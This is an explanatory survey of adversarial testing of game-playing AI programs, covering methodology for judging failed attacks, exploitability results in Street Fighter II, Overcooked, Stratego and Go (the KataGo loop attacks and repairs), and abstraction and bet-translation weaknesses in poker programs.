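An adversary may fail because the victim is strong or because the adversary's training went wrong, and a tester could easily confuse the two. For example, Timbers and colleagues (2020) attacked copies of a chess program saved at different points in its training. The adversary beat the copy from 50,000 training steps but not those from 100,000 steps or later, and two more runs gave similar results.

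A good enough attack on the later copies clearly existed. Without search, the program's network could not beat the chess engine Stockfish at its lowest level, and the full program could not beat it above level five. The researchers think the adversary failed because it never won at the start and so had nothing to learn from. They suggest first training its network on games that the victim plays against itself, so that it can at least evaluate positions.

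A tester can guard against this kind of mistake by first attacking a victim with a known flaw. If the adversary can't find that flaw, its failure against the real target is only weak evidence that the target is hard to exploit. The test victim should be about as hard to beat as the target, since the chess adversary passed an easy test (the 50,000-step copy) and then failed a harder one. A tester can make such a victim by adding a deliberate mistake to a copy of the target, in a situation that takes some effort to reach.

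Test results can put an upper bound on the win rate of the adversary tested, but another adversary, or the same one after more training, might win every game. Suppose an adversary wins none of 1,000 independent games. If its true win rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^1000. That chance is at least 5% only if p is at most about 0.003, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the adversary wins at most about 0.3% of its games. In general, no wins in n games gives a bound of about 3/n. The calculation requires independent games, so it doesn't apply if both players are deterministic and always start from the same position, because every game is then identical.

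Varying the attack's settings matters more than playing extra games with one adversary. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) measures how much the choice of settings affects the result. The victims control simulated robots, and the adversaries make small changes to what the robots sense instead of playing as opponents. These adversaries also have to learn by trial and error how to make a fixed policy fail, so their success also depends on the settings.

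One study trained policies with six defences and attacked each with 432 versions of an adversary called PA-AD, one for each combination of training settings. It then identified the most damaging 5% of combinations (about 22) for each defence. These combinations overlapped little across defences. Settings tuned on one victim may therefore fail against another and make it look safer than it is. Earlier studies typically used between 30 and about 200 attackers per victim, and often did not report which settings they had tried.

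The best type of attack also differed between victims. The table gives average scores for two defences on a simulated two-legged walker, where a lower score means a more damaging attack. Each average is for the best settings the researchers found, and individual scores varied widely around it.

| Defence | No attack | Robust SARSA attack | SA-RL attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA-ATLA | 5,781 | 1,624 | 4,701 |
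| Advis | 4,627 | 3,190 | 2,155 |

A tester who used only SA-RL would conclude that PA-ATLA keeps most of its score under attack and is much more robust than Advis, the researchers' own method. When both attacks are used, PA-ATLA's lowest score is 1,624 and Advis's is 2,155, so Advis ranks as more robust.

Averaging over many attackers can hide the failures that a worst-case test is meant to find. When Andam and colleagues ranked five policies by mean or median score across the 432 attacks, the top-ranked policy was one that failed catastrophically against a few of them. They recommend reporting the lowest score, or the average score over the worst few per cent of attacks.

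Such thorough testing takes a lot of computing. Each victim in the main comparison faced 2,328 trained attackers, and testing all six methods on one simulated robot took about 8,300 processor-hours. The researchers also tried to save time by testing only 7 to 56 randomly chosen combinations of settings. This never found a stronger attack than the full search, although it came closer as the number of combinations grew. Anyone who reports a failed attack should therefore give the number of settings and random starting points, the length of training, the computing time and the access that the adversary had, so that readers can judge how serious the attempt was.

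### When every policy fails

Ding used trained adversaries to compare six training methods for Street Fighter II, in matches where both players control the same character. Five methods train two sides against each other, and the sixth trains a policy only against the game's built-in computer opponent. Ding froze the highest-rated policy from each of the five methods and the policy from the sixth, then trained a new opponent against each with the standard algorithm PPO until the opponent stopped improving.

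The table shows the new opponents' win rates, averaged over three runs, against policies that start on the left or right of the screen. Ding calls these win rates exploitability. By the definition used here, however, exploitability is roughly the win rate minus 50 percentage points, because evenly matched players would each win about half the time.

| Training method for the victim | Win rate against left-side policy | Win rate against right-side policy |
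|---|---|---|
| Built-in opponent only | 99% | 99% |
| Independent learning | 96% | 91% |
| Two-timescale learning | 96% | 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | 100% | 95% |
| Policy-space response oracles | 97% | 88% |
| League training | 94% | 94% |

League training, the most elaborate of these methods, trains a whole population, including agents trained only to beat the main ones. It used more than ten times as many training steps as independent learning, and its left-side policy had a much higher match rating, 1,682 compared with 1,082. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 600 points higher should win about 97% of games. Yet a trained opponent beat the two policies almost equally often.

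The opponents won nearly every game, which is enough to establish serious weaknesses in all six policies even if the attacks were imperfect. The results are much less useful for ranking the methods. Ding recommends using the same algorithm and settings against every victim for fairness, but Andam and colleagues' results suggest that identical settings can favour some victims. Tuning the attack separately for each victim, with the same budget each time, would be fairer and might change the order of policies whose results differ by only a few percentage points.

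### Adversaries in cooperative games

In a two-player zero-sum game, an adversary that lowers the victim's score raises its own. In a cooperative game, the players share a score, so training the adversary to minimise the victim's score rewards it for ruining the task. Suppose a victim and an adversary each choose one of two meeting places, and both score 1 if they choose the same place and 0 otherwise. Only the adversary can also refuse to take part, in which case both score −1. An adversary trained to minimise the victim's score will always refuse. The victim can do nothing about this, so the attack reveals no mistake that the victim could correct.

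*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar game to explain its remedy, which requires the adversary's policy to be a best response to at least one policy its partner could have. Refusing is never a best response, so the rule excludes it. Choosing the second meeting place is a best response to a partner who goes there, so the adversary may choose it even when the victim always goes to the first. The score is then 0, and the victim can learn from it. If the victim chooses each place half the time, it averages 0.5 with any partner who satisfies the rule.

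In a two-player zero-sum game, this requirement changes nothing. The most damaging adversary is already a best response to the victim itself.

The rule is hard to enforce directly because the training program would have to check, for every policy it considers, whether a suitable partner exists. Lauffer and colleagues instead add a third policy, the manipulator. The adversary trains mainly with the manipulator to maximize their joint score, so it always has an incentive to play well. The manipulator is trained to play so that the habits the adversary learns from it will work badly with the victim. The training program does this by calculating how a change in the manipulator's play would alter the adversary's next learning steps. After training, the tester discards the manipulator and pairs the adversary with the victim.

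They tested the method in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The victim had learned by playing with copies of itself. It scored 240 with a copy and 4.6 with the trained adversary. In one failure, the victim's strategy relied on both cooks moving clockwise around each other, but the adversary moved anticlockwise and they blocked each other. Moving anticlockwise works well when both cooks do it, so the victim could have the same trouble with an ordinary new partner.

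The researchers also used a game in which two players score by collecting coins of the same colour without seeing each other's position. They compared an unrestricted adversary with two rational ones, one that tries to minimise the score and one that looks for a partner with whom the victim does badly but a different policy does well. The table gives the average scores of three of the victims.

| How the victim was trained | Score in training | With unrestricted adversary | With rational adversary that lowers the score | With rational adversary that seeks a gap |
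|---|---|---|---|---|
| With copies of itself | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Against a score-lowering rational adversary | 0.65 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Against a gap-seeking rational adversary | 0.93 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The unrestricted adversary held every victim to 0 by collecting no coins, so its results can't distinguish a good partner from a bad one. A failed attack doesn't show that a victim is robust. The score-lowering adversary found almost no weakness in the victim in the top row, but the gap-seeking adversary cut that victim's score to 0.16.

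The rationality rule suits a victim that will work with unfamiliar but well-meaning partners. If some partners may want the task to fail, the tester should instead allow sabotage and measure how much of the damage the victim could have prevented.

### Ataraxos: matches without a trained adversary

Stratego is a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ataraxos, the first program to beat the best human players. In a 20-game series against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, it won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1. It then won 38 of 40 games against visitors to the 2025 world championship, and at least 97 of 100 against each of five older programs.

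All of these tests were matches. In the 2026 revision, neither the paper's main text nor its description of methods mentions training an adversary against the frozen program. Sokota and colleagues did find that letting the policy lose its randomness too quickly during training often made it easy to exploit.

The series against Niemeijer was nonetheless closer to an attack than an ordinary match. He knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, had three weeks to prepare between games, and earned an extra $100 for each win. Sokota and colleagues contrast this with the 2022 evaluation of DeepNash, an earlier Stratego program from DeepMind. DeepNash won 42 of 50 online games, but its opponents did not know they were playing a program with a fixed policy, so they had no reason to search for a repeatable weakness. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash lost to most of the highest-ranked players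 who faced it.

Even so, 20 games give an attacker very little to learn from. The adversaries in Go and Street Fighter II learned from far more experience than any person could gather. Ataraxos is clearly stronger than the best human players under match conditions, but its exploitability is unknown.

ISMCTS-BR can't fill the gap in its present form, because the adversary would have to track the probability of each of Stratego's more than 10^33 possible arrangements of hidden pieces. An adversary that learns only from playing games, as in Ding's experiments, would avoid this problem. It could also follow a curriculum, practising against Ataraxos's network without search before facing the full program. Without search, Ataraxos needs about 0.004 seconds of processor time per move, compared with 1.26 seconds for the version that played Niemeijer. Sokota and colleagues have published their code,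 and training Ataraxos itself cost less than $8,000, so other researchers may be able to run such a test.

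## Repairing a policy and attacking it again: the evidence from Go

Researchers trained a series of adversaries against the Go program KataGo between 2022 and 2024, and its developer retrained it to resist them. The repaired versions nearly always beat the old adversaries but kept losing to new ones.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and try to surround more of the board than the opponent. Connected stones of one colour form a group. A player captures a group by filling all its liberties, which are the empty points next to it. A player may also pass, and the game ends when both pass in a row. In the tests described here, White receives 6.5 extra points for moving second, so games can't be drawn.

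David Wu released KataGo in 2019, and it became the strongest Go program available to the public. Like AlphaZero, it learns by playing against itself and chooses moves with a neural network and a tree search. The number of "visits" per move measures how much it searches.

### The first attack

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked the strongest KataGo network of mid-2022. They estimate that it plays better than any human with about 128 visits or more. They could run the network on any position but could not read its weights. Their adversary began as a small, randomly initialized network and trained against increasingly strong versions of KataGo, the last of which used 131,072 visits. The adversary played about 1 million games, compared with 57 million for KataGo.

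Training the adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, where one GPU-day is one Nvidia V100 processor running for a day. Wang and colleagues put this at 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, a follow-up study by Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), gives a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute, which lowers the share to 10%.

The adversary, using 600 visits, won 973 of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. KataGo's exploitability at this setting is therefore at least about 47 percentage points, out of a possible 50. More search helped, but KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games with 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

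Yet the adversary is a poor Go player. Wang and colleagues put it on a public server for a month, where it played over 2,300 games and ranked at about the level of a novice. Amateurs beat the adversary, even though it beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals. They looked for this circular pattern because it distinguishes exploiting a specific weakness from playing better Go.

The adversary found its winning strategy late in training. After about 220 million training steps, it regularly beat KataGo playing without search, but almost never won when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. Its win rate against 4,096 visits reached 65% after 750 GPU-days and 94% after 1,206. A tester who stopped at 220 million steps would have concluded that search protects KataGo.

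### Why KataGo misjudges encircled groups

The attack begins with a small group of the adversary's stones that looks certain to be captured. KataGo surrounds the group with a closed loop of its own stones. The adversary then slowly surrounds the loop from outside and fills its liberties. KataGo could save the loop by capturing the stones inside it or breaking through the outer ring, but it usually evaluates the loop as safe and does neither. For most of the game it estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and this estimate often drops sharply only one move before it loses the whole loop.

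In one game that Wang and colleagues analyse, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning passed 90% before the tenth move. Until move 189, it could still have saved the loop with moves that they think even a player with a few months' experience might find.

Wu suggests that the network counts the loop's liberties more than once. Information about liberties passes from stone to stone, and the network doesn't detect when that information has gone all the way around a loop, so it counts far more liberties than the group has. Loops like this are rare in ordinary games, so self-play gave KataGo little chance to correct the error.

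Wang and colleagues tested whether the loop was responsible by comparing pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones. The change broke the loop but barely affected the score, the safety of any group or the best next move. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. A few sets of neurons in the network's 26th layer responded strongly to the difference, and retraining KataGo on loop positions changed the same sets. These experiments link the error to loops but don't confirm Wu's explanation, since the mistake may begin in an earlier layer.

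Search can make up for some of the network's error. In eight of ten positions where KataGo had missed its last chance to win using 1,600 visits, it found a winning move with 500,000 visits. But an adversary trained against more search learned to set deeper traps. In this adversary's games, KataGo's last chance to win came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 for an earlier version of the adversary. In five positions from games against KataGo with 1 million visits, KataGo did not find a correct move even with a billion visits.

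### Other programs and a human attacker

Without further training, the adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs. These win rates are too low to show on their own that either program is exploitable, but they are surprising for such a weak player, especially since the adversary planned its moves as if it were facing KataGo.

Human play gave much stronger evidence. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the adversary's games and then used the same strategy without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program run on a public server by someone unconnected with the team. He also won after giving it nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would let a professional beat practically anyone. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits each. Other players have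 since beaten several more programs the same way.

Pelrine needed only a few practice games and no access to these programs' networks. An attacker could therefore find a weakness in a public program and use it against a private one. A trained adversary, not Pelrine, discovered this weakness. Professionals and enthusiasts had been able to use KataGo for years, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited it this way before.

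### Exploits that depend on the rules of the test

The team's first adversary used a different trick. It held a small corner and scattered stones across the rest of the board, where KataGo could easily have captured them. KataGo then passed, the adversary passed too, and the computer scored the board as it stood. Under the scoring rules used, a region counts for a player only if it contains no enemy stones, so the adversary scored its corner while KataGo got nothing for much larger areas. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo predicted after its last move that it would win by an average of 134 points, but it lost by an average of 86.

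Human players would have agreed that the scattered stones were dead, removed them and given KataGo the win. The trick also stopped working when KataGo used 32 or more visits.

Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained under these scoring rules, received them as an input and played with its human-style options switched off. The weakness is therefore real by the definition of exploitability, because the policy loses in the game the researchers specified. But it doesn't carry over to games that people score. The attack took very little compute, 20 GPU-days, and won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo without search.

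The researchers blocked the trick with a rule that forbids KataGo from passing until passing can no longer change the result. The passing adversary then lost all 1,000 of its games. But the rule introduced a new weakness. In some Go positions, whichever player moves first in an area loses stones there, so both should leave it alone. Once no useful moves remained elsewhere, the rule forced KataGo to play in such areas, and another adversary learned to set them up. This second adversary lost when KataGo played without the rule.

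The loop attack doesn't depend on scoring, because it wins by capturing KataGo's stones. Wang and colleagues trained this adversary against KataGo with the passing rule in place. Pelrine's wins on the public server came under normal human playing conditions.

Other settings can create false exploits too. During training, one of Tseng and colleagues' adversaries learned to drag games out to a 900-move limit, when the computer would score the unfinished board. This happened in 59% of training games until the researchers began counting such games as losses. A tester can catch these exploits by looking at how the adversary wins, then changing the suspect rule and playing the games again.

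### Retraining KataGo on the attack

From December 2022, Wu started 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions in which the loop attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won only 118 of 2,000 games against KataGo without search, and it lost all 400 against KataGo with search. Wang and colleagues then continued training the adversary against the repaired versions. It won 47% of its games against the May 2023 version at 4,096 visits, still by capturing loops.

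Tseng and colleagues attacked two later versions. The table gives the compute used to train each adversary, in GPU-days. The extra compute is for training beyond the adversary it started from, and the total includes the compute for that earlier adversary. The percentage is the total relative to the compute used to train the victim.

| KataGo version | Adversary started from | Extra cost | Total cost | Win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate with more search |
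|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Random network | 2,223 | 2,223 (10%) | 97% | 72% at 10 million |
| May 2023 | 2022 adversary | 1,155 | 3,378 (13%) | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| December 2023 | May 2023 adversary | 1,098 | 4,476 (13%) | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024 | May 2023 adversary | 293 | 3,671 (9%) | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |

In February 2024, Wu added positions from the attacks on the December version to KataGo's training. This repair cut the win rate of the adversary in the third row from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits. The new adversary in the last row got around the repair by building a larger, longer loop.

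At 4,096 visits, the lower bound on exploitability is 15 percentage points for the December 2023 version and 25 for the May 2024 version. At 65,536 visits, the bound for the May 2024 version is only 6 points, although the adversary won those games with less than a hundredth of the victim's search.

An attacker who already had the earlier adversaries needed fewer extra GPU-days for each new attack, and only 293 for the version of KataGo that had trained longest against the attack. The total compute, including the training of those earlier adversaries, rose. But the compute used to train KataGo nearly doubled over the same period, so the attacker's total stayed at roughly a tenth of KataGo's.

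Attacks on the repaired versions also achieved less with the compute they used. The original adversary won 94% of games at 4,096 visits after 1,206 GPU-days. None of the later adversaries in the table did as well against a repaired version, so matching that win rate would probably take more compute. Wang and colleagues roughly projected that winning 90% of games against the May 2023 version might take about 10,000 GPU-days. That projection may be too high, because the May 2024 adversary won 75% of games against a later version with far less compute and was still improving when Tseng and colleagues stopped training it.

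Luck in training complicates the comparison further. The May 2024 adversary also beat the December version more often than the December 2023 adversary did, winning 35% of games at 65,536 visits compared with 27%, despite less training. Tseng and colleagues think the December adversary had settled on a narrow form of the attack that was hard to improve.

The researchers also found an attack that doesn't use loops. They started training this adversary from an early stage of the 2022 run, before the loop strategy had developed, so that it would be freer to explore. It learned to make the December 2023 version of KataGo give away two stones for no reason. KataGo played as if it could capture one stone back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position made that illegal, and one of the adversary's dead groups came back to life. The adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits, and its training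 took a total of 1,861 GPU-days, or 6% of the victim's. Its win rate fell sharply once KataGo used more than about 1,000 visits. After Wu added positions from this attack to KataGo's training, the adversary lost all 200 games against the May 2024 version.

Pelrine reproduced several of the new attacks by hand. The attack on the December 2023 version took him over 20 attempts at 512 visits. The larger loop worked against the same version on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits. The two-stone trick worked for him only when KataGo played without search.

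### Nine rounds of attack and repair

Wu's repairs used a small number of positions, partly to protect KataGo's normal strength. Tseng and colleagues tried a more thorough defence, starting from the 2022 version. In each of nine rounds, they first trained KataGo against the latest adversary in 18% of its games and against itself in the rest, then froze KataGo and trained the adversary to beat it again.

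KataGo quickly learned to win over 95% of games against each new adversary at 256 visits, and could still beat the earlier ones. But the ninth adversary won 59% of games against the final version of KataGo at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training this adversary took 1,005 GPU-days in the last round and 7,337 in total, or 26% of the compute used to train its victim.

All nine adversaries used loops, which differed in size, position and the shape of the stones inside. A person who can stop one of these attacks can almost certainly stop them all, but KataGo had to learn each variation separately.

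The adversaries in rounds five, six and eight did badly against KataGo with 16 or more visits. A tester who stopped after any of those rounds might have concluded that the program was repaired. But the ninth adversary beat all nine versions, even at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the three weaker adversaries had probably got stuck during training.

They also tested the final version against two adversaries from outside the nine rounds. One started from the early stage of the 2022 run, took 1,401 GPU-days in total (5% of the compute used to train the victim), and won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The other started from the finished 2022 adversary, took 2,434 GPU-days (9%), and won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. The ninth adversary's 59% win rate shows that the repaired program is still vulnerable at a few thousand visits, although these two results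 alone would suggest it is nearly safe.

Over the nine rounds, the repairs took 282 GPU-days and the attacks 5,114. Blocking a known attack therefore takes much less compute than finding a new one. But the defender has to do both, since retraining helped only against attacks KataGo had already met and close variants of them. The repairs also weakened KataGo's play somewhat. With 4,096 visits each, the unrepaired 2022 version won 66% of its games against the final version.

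### Replacing the network

KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from neighbouring points. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local method of judging groups that fails on large ones. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a new program with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Training took 563 GPU-days, and they estimate that, with enough search, the program plays at the level of top professionals.

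The original adversary, which had never played this program, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After another 409 GPU-days of training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. Its training took 2,632 GPU-days in total, more than four times as much as the victim's, so the attack required little compute only for someone who already had the earlier adversary. Pelrine also beat the program by hand at 65,536 visits and found it the easiest of his targets.

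The transformer makes the same kind of error. In a position on an 11-by-11 board that Black should win, it gave White an 80% chance of winning at 512 visits. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the loop, its estimate for White fell to 1.7%. So convolution is not the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program plays only opponents that share its blind spots, but they haven't tested other training methods. They also didn't attack the larger KataGo networks released from May 2024 onward.

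### Do rare positions matter?

Someone who uses KataGo to practise or analyse games could reasonably reply that large loops almost never appear in normal games. An error that affects very few positions does little harm when nobody is looking for it, and a repair that weakens ordinary play could do more.

An opponent who wants to win can exploit a weakness even if it appears only in rare positions, because the opponent helps choose the positions. Loops were rare because players had no reason to create them. Once people knew about the weakness, they could create loops on purpose.

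The reply is stronger for positions that an opponent can't bring about. Wang and colleagues constructed a position in which Black has a simple winning plan, but when KataGo plays both sides, Black loses 40% of the games. This is a blind spot, but it makes KataGo more exploitable only if some opponent can steer the game into such a position.

Another reply is that every player has weaknesses, so Tseng and colleagues ask whether a person of ordinary skill who took over at the critical moment, without hindsight, would consistently do better than the program. An amateur would do so in all their attacks. By contrast, the transformer program lost to Ryan Li, a professional, after misplaying an opening that is notoriously difficult for people too. Li gained an early advantage and won by playing accurately for the rest of the game. The program won a second game, in which Li agreed to avoid that opening.

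## Attackers with moves the model leaves out

The adversaries that beat KataGo played under the same rules it had trained with. Many poker programs, however, are trained in a model game, a simplified version of poker that is small enough to solve. The model may include only a few bet sizes or treat similar hands as identical. In the real game, an attacker can make any legal bet and knows its own cards exactly. A strategy with zero exploitability in the model can therefore lose heavily in the real game, and making the model more accurate sometimes makes the strategy more exploitable there.

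### A game with four attacks

*Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* (Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues, 2009) illustrates the problem with a game in which both players choose once, at the same time. The defender picks A or B, the attacker picks a, b, c or d, and the table shows how much the defender receives from the attacker.

| Defender's choice | Attacker plays a | Attacker plays b | Attacker plays c | Attacker plays d |
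|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

If the defender plays B with probability q, its average payoff is 7 against a, 2 + 8q against b, 8 − 3q against c and 6q against d. The attacker picks the move that gives the defender the lowest payoff. As q rises, the payoff against c falls and the payoff against d grows, so the defender does best when the two are equal, which happens at q = 8/9. The defender then averages 16/3, or about 5.33, against c and d and more against a and b, so the value of the full game is 16/3.

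Suppose a developer models only a and b. The guaranteed payoff in the model is the smaller of 7 and 2 + 8q, which is 7 for every q from 5/8 to 1. All of these strategies have zero exploitability in the model, so the developer can't use the model to choose between them. In the full game, the strategy with q = 8/9 still has zero exploitability. At q = 5/8, however, the attacker can play d and hold the defender to 3.75, so the true exploitability (the exploitability in the full game) is 1.58.

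Now the developer adds c, which makes the model more accurate. The only optimal strategy is now q = 6/11, where the payoffs against b and c are equal. It guarantees 6.36 in the model, but in the full game the attacker plays d and the defender gets only 3.27. The strategy's true exploitability is 2.06, higher than that of any strategy that was optimal in the smaller model.

| Attacker's moves in the model | Optimal probability of B | Guaranteed payoff in the model | Guaranteed payoff in the full game | True exploitability |
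|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 5/8 to 1 | 7 | 3.75 to 5.33 | 0 to 1.58 |
| a, b, c | 6/11 | 6.36 | 3.27 | 2.06 |
| a, b, d | 1 | 6 | 5 | 0.33 |
| a, b, c, d | 8/9 | 5.33 | 5.33 | 0 |

The strategy gets worse because c is the attacker's best answer to B and d is the best answer to A. A model with c but not d includes a reason to avoid B but omits the main reason to avoid A, so the defender shifts towards A, where d does the most damage. The number of moves in a model is a poor guide to its accuracy, since a model with only c and d would give exactly the right strategy.

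A strategy with zero exploitability in a model can be arbitrarily exploitable in the full game. Suppose that d pays the defender −1,000 against A instead of 0. The model includes only a, b and c, so its solution is still q = 6/11, with a guaranteed payoff of 6.36 in the model. In the full game, this strategy would lose an average of 451 to an attacker who plays d, while always playing B would guarantee 5.

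Giving the defender more options in the model can also make its strategy more exploitable. If the model contains only B and c, the defender has to play B, which guarantees 5 in the full game. If the developer adds A, the defender switches to it, because A yields 8 against c and the attacker in the model has no other move to respond with. But A guarantees only 0 in the full game, so the true exploitability rises from 0.33 to 5.33.

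### Lost payoff and exploitability

In the model with a, b and c, the best strategy guarantees 6.36, and in the full game it guarantees only 3.27. This fall of 3.09 is larger than the true exploitability of 2.06, because the model also overstates the value of the game. Once the attacker can play d, no strategy can guarantee more than 5.33. In general:

fall in guaranteed payoff = (model's value − true value) + (true exploitability − exploitability in the model)

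Here the two parts are 1.03 and 2.06. Someone who relied on the promised 6.36 would be short by the full 3.09, but a better strategy could have prevented only 2.06 of that.

Giving the attacker extra moves can never raise a strategy's guaranteed payoff, because the attacker can ignore them, but it can raise or lower the strategy's exploitability. The perfect strategy, q = 8/9, has an exploitability of zero in the full game but 1.03 in the model with a, b and c, where it guarantees 5.33 and another strategy guarantees 6.36. Without further information about the missing moves, a strategy's exploitability in a model is neither an upper nor a lower limit on its true exploitability.

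### The same effect in small poker games

Waugh and colleagues found these effects without constructing special poker games. They used a no-limit version of Leduc hold'em in which each player starts with 12 chips and can choose among twelve bet sizes, from a quarter of the pot to all in. They solved several models with fewer bet sizes, then calculated the exact exploitability of the first player's strategy against an opponent who could use all twelve. The table gives the results in thousandths of a bet (one chip) per hand.

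| Defender's bets in the model | Attacker: all in only | Attacker: pot and all in | Attacker: half pot, pot, twice the pot and all in | Attacker: all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in only | 238.0 | not reported | 116.8 | 5.7 |
| Pot and all in | 246.2 | 373.3 | 138.3 | 2.8 |
| Half pot, pot, twice the pot and all in | not reported | not reported | 94.0 | 0.4 |
| All twelve | 247.7 | 390.4 | 103.2 | 0 |

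Adding pot-sized bets for both players raises exploitability from 238 to 373. Adding half-pot bets as well lowers it to 185, and adding bets of twice the pot lowers it to 94. A developer who compared only two of these models could therefore conclude that adding bet sizes helps or that it hurts, depending on which two they chose.

Including all of the attacker's bets in the model matters far more than including all of the defender's. A defender who can only go all in is exploitable for just 5.7 if the model includes all of the attacker's bets, while a defender with all twelve bets is exploitable for 390 if the model gives the attacker only two. The results in the last column improve steadily as the defender gets more bets, and a theorem in the next section explains why. But solving a model with an unrestricted attacker is usually impractical in large games. Leduc is also very small, and a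 defender who could only go all in would probably do much worse with the deeper stacks of full no-limit hold'em.

### A program that knew its cards but few bets

Lisý and Bowling found a much larger gap in full no-limit hold'em. One program in their tests distinguished every possible hand, but its model allowed only folding, calling, betting the pot and going all in. A full best-response calculation put the program's exploitability at 90 mbb/g against an attacker limited to the same options. When local best response could choose among 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, it won 2,403 ± 87 mbb/g against the program.

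The program lost 2,403, more than three times what it would have lost by folding every hand. That loss is only a lower bound on its exploitability, so the true figure is at least 26 times the 90 calculated for the restricted game. The calculation was correct for that game, but the game left out most of the attacker's legal bets.

The attacker still won 1,849 mbb/g with only five bet sizes: the minimum, two, four and eight times the pot, and all in. A tester who can't analyse every legal move can therefore learn a lot by adding a few that the model lacks. As with the other programs, the attacker did worse when it used its bets from the start of the hand, winning 1,607 mbb/g with all 56 sizes.

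### How programs translate unfamiliar bets

The program lost so much partly because it had no reply prepared for bets outside its model. Like most poker programs of the time, it treated such a bet as one in the model and used the reply to that bet. This method is called action translation. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) illustrates it with an auction. If the model includes a bid of $100 but not $101, the program treats a bid of $101 as $100.

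Translation does little harm when the actual bet is close to a modelled one. *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* (2013) notes that a player with a $20,000 stack probably gains little from being able to tell a $99 bet from a $101 bet. Wide gaps between modelled bets are the danger. Waugh and colleagues describe a rule used by a 2007 competition program. If a bet b lies between modelled bets s and t, with s < t, the program treats it as s when b/s is smaller than t/b, which means b is below the square root of s × t, and otherwise as t.

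Suppose all the community cards have been dealt, the pot is 100 chips, and the program's model includes bets of 100 and 400. The program holds a hand that beats a bluff but loses to a strong hand. If it folds more than 50% of the time to a bet of 100, bluffing with that bet is profitable, because the bluffer risks 100 to win 100. For a bet of 400, bluffing is profitable if the program folds more than 80% of the time. Suppose the program folds exactly 50% of the time to a bet of 100 and 80% to a bet of 400. The rule treats bets below 200 as bets of 100 and bets above 200 as bets of 400.

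| Attacker's real bet | Bet the program replies to | How often the program folds | Folding rate at which a bluff breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 190 | 100 | 50% | 66% |
| 210 | 400 | 80% | 68% |

The program calls a bet of 190 half the time but a bet of 210 only 20% of the time, so the attacker can bet 190 with a strong hand and 210 as a bluff. The strong hand then wins an average of 100 + 0.5 × 190 = 195 chips, compared with 150 from a bet of 100 and 180 from a bet of 400. The bluff wins an average of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 210 = 38 chips, whereas bluffing with either modelled bet breaks even.

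Researchers tried to remove this sudden switch by randomising the translation. Schnizlein, Bowling and Szafron (2009), in *Probabilistic State Translation in Extensive Games with Large Action Sets*, showed that always choosing the closest modelled bet can make a program very exploitable. Their method chooses randomly between modelled bets, giving more weight to those closer to the real bet. This significantly reduced exploitability. In the example, a program that treated the 190 bet as 100 about 48% of the time, and as 400 otherwise, would fold at the right overall rate of 66%.

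*Action Translation in Extensive-Form Games with Large Action Spaces* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2013) found that the earlier translation rules were still highly exploitable and had no theoretical justification. The paper's own rule, the pseudo-harmonic mapping, gives the same 48% in this example. But folding at the right rate in one simple situation doesn't fix the program's play in the rest of the hand. After calling a bet of 190, the program is playing for a pot of 480 chips with a strategy meant for a pot of 300 or 900. If more betting follows, it miscalculates how much it could win and how much it should risk.

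Schmid calls randomised translation "a Band-Aid on a bullet wound", and Lisý and Bowling's results support that view. Local best response still won 1,981 ± 224 mbb/g from their program when it used a randomised translation rule, compared with 2,403 when it used the fixed rule.

### Solving the position during play

A program can avoid translation by computing a new strategy from the actual pot and stacks after an unfamiliar bet. Brown and Sandholm tested this in a form of hold'em that ends after the second betting round. The attacker could bet half the pot, three quarters of it or the whole pot, but the defender's model lacked the three-quarter bet. Neither player's model grouped hands, so the test isolated the effect of the missing bet.

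With the pseudo-harmonic rule, the defender's exploitability was 1,465 mbb/g. Solving the rest of the game after each three-quarter bet instead reduced it to between 119 and 150 mbb/g, depending on the method. The new solutions still left out later three-quarter bets, so the defender had to solve again after each one.

Solving to the end of the game takes too long in larger games. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) repeats the test but solves only to the end of the first betting round and estimates the value of what follows. This makes the problem about 10,000 times smaller, and the resulting strategy is almost as good.

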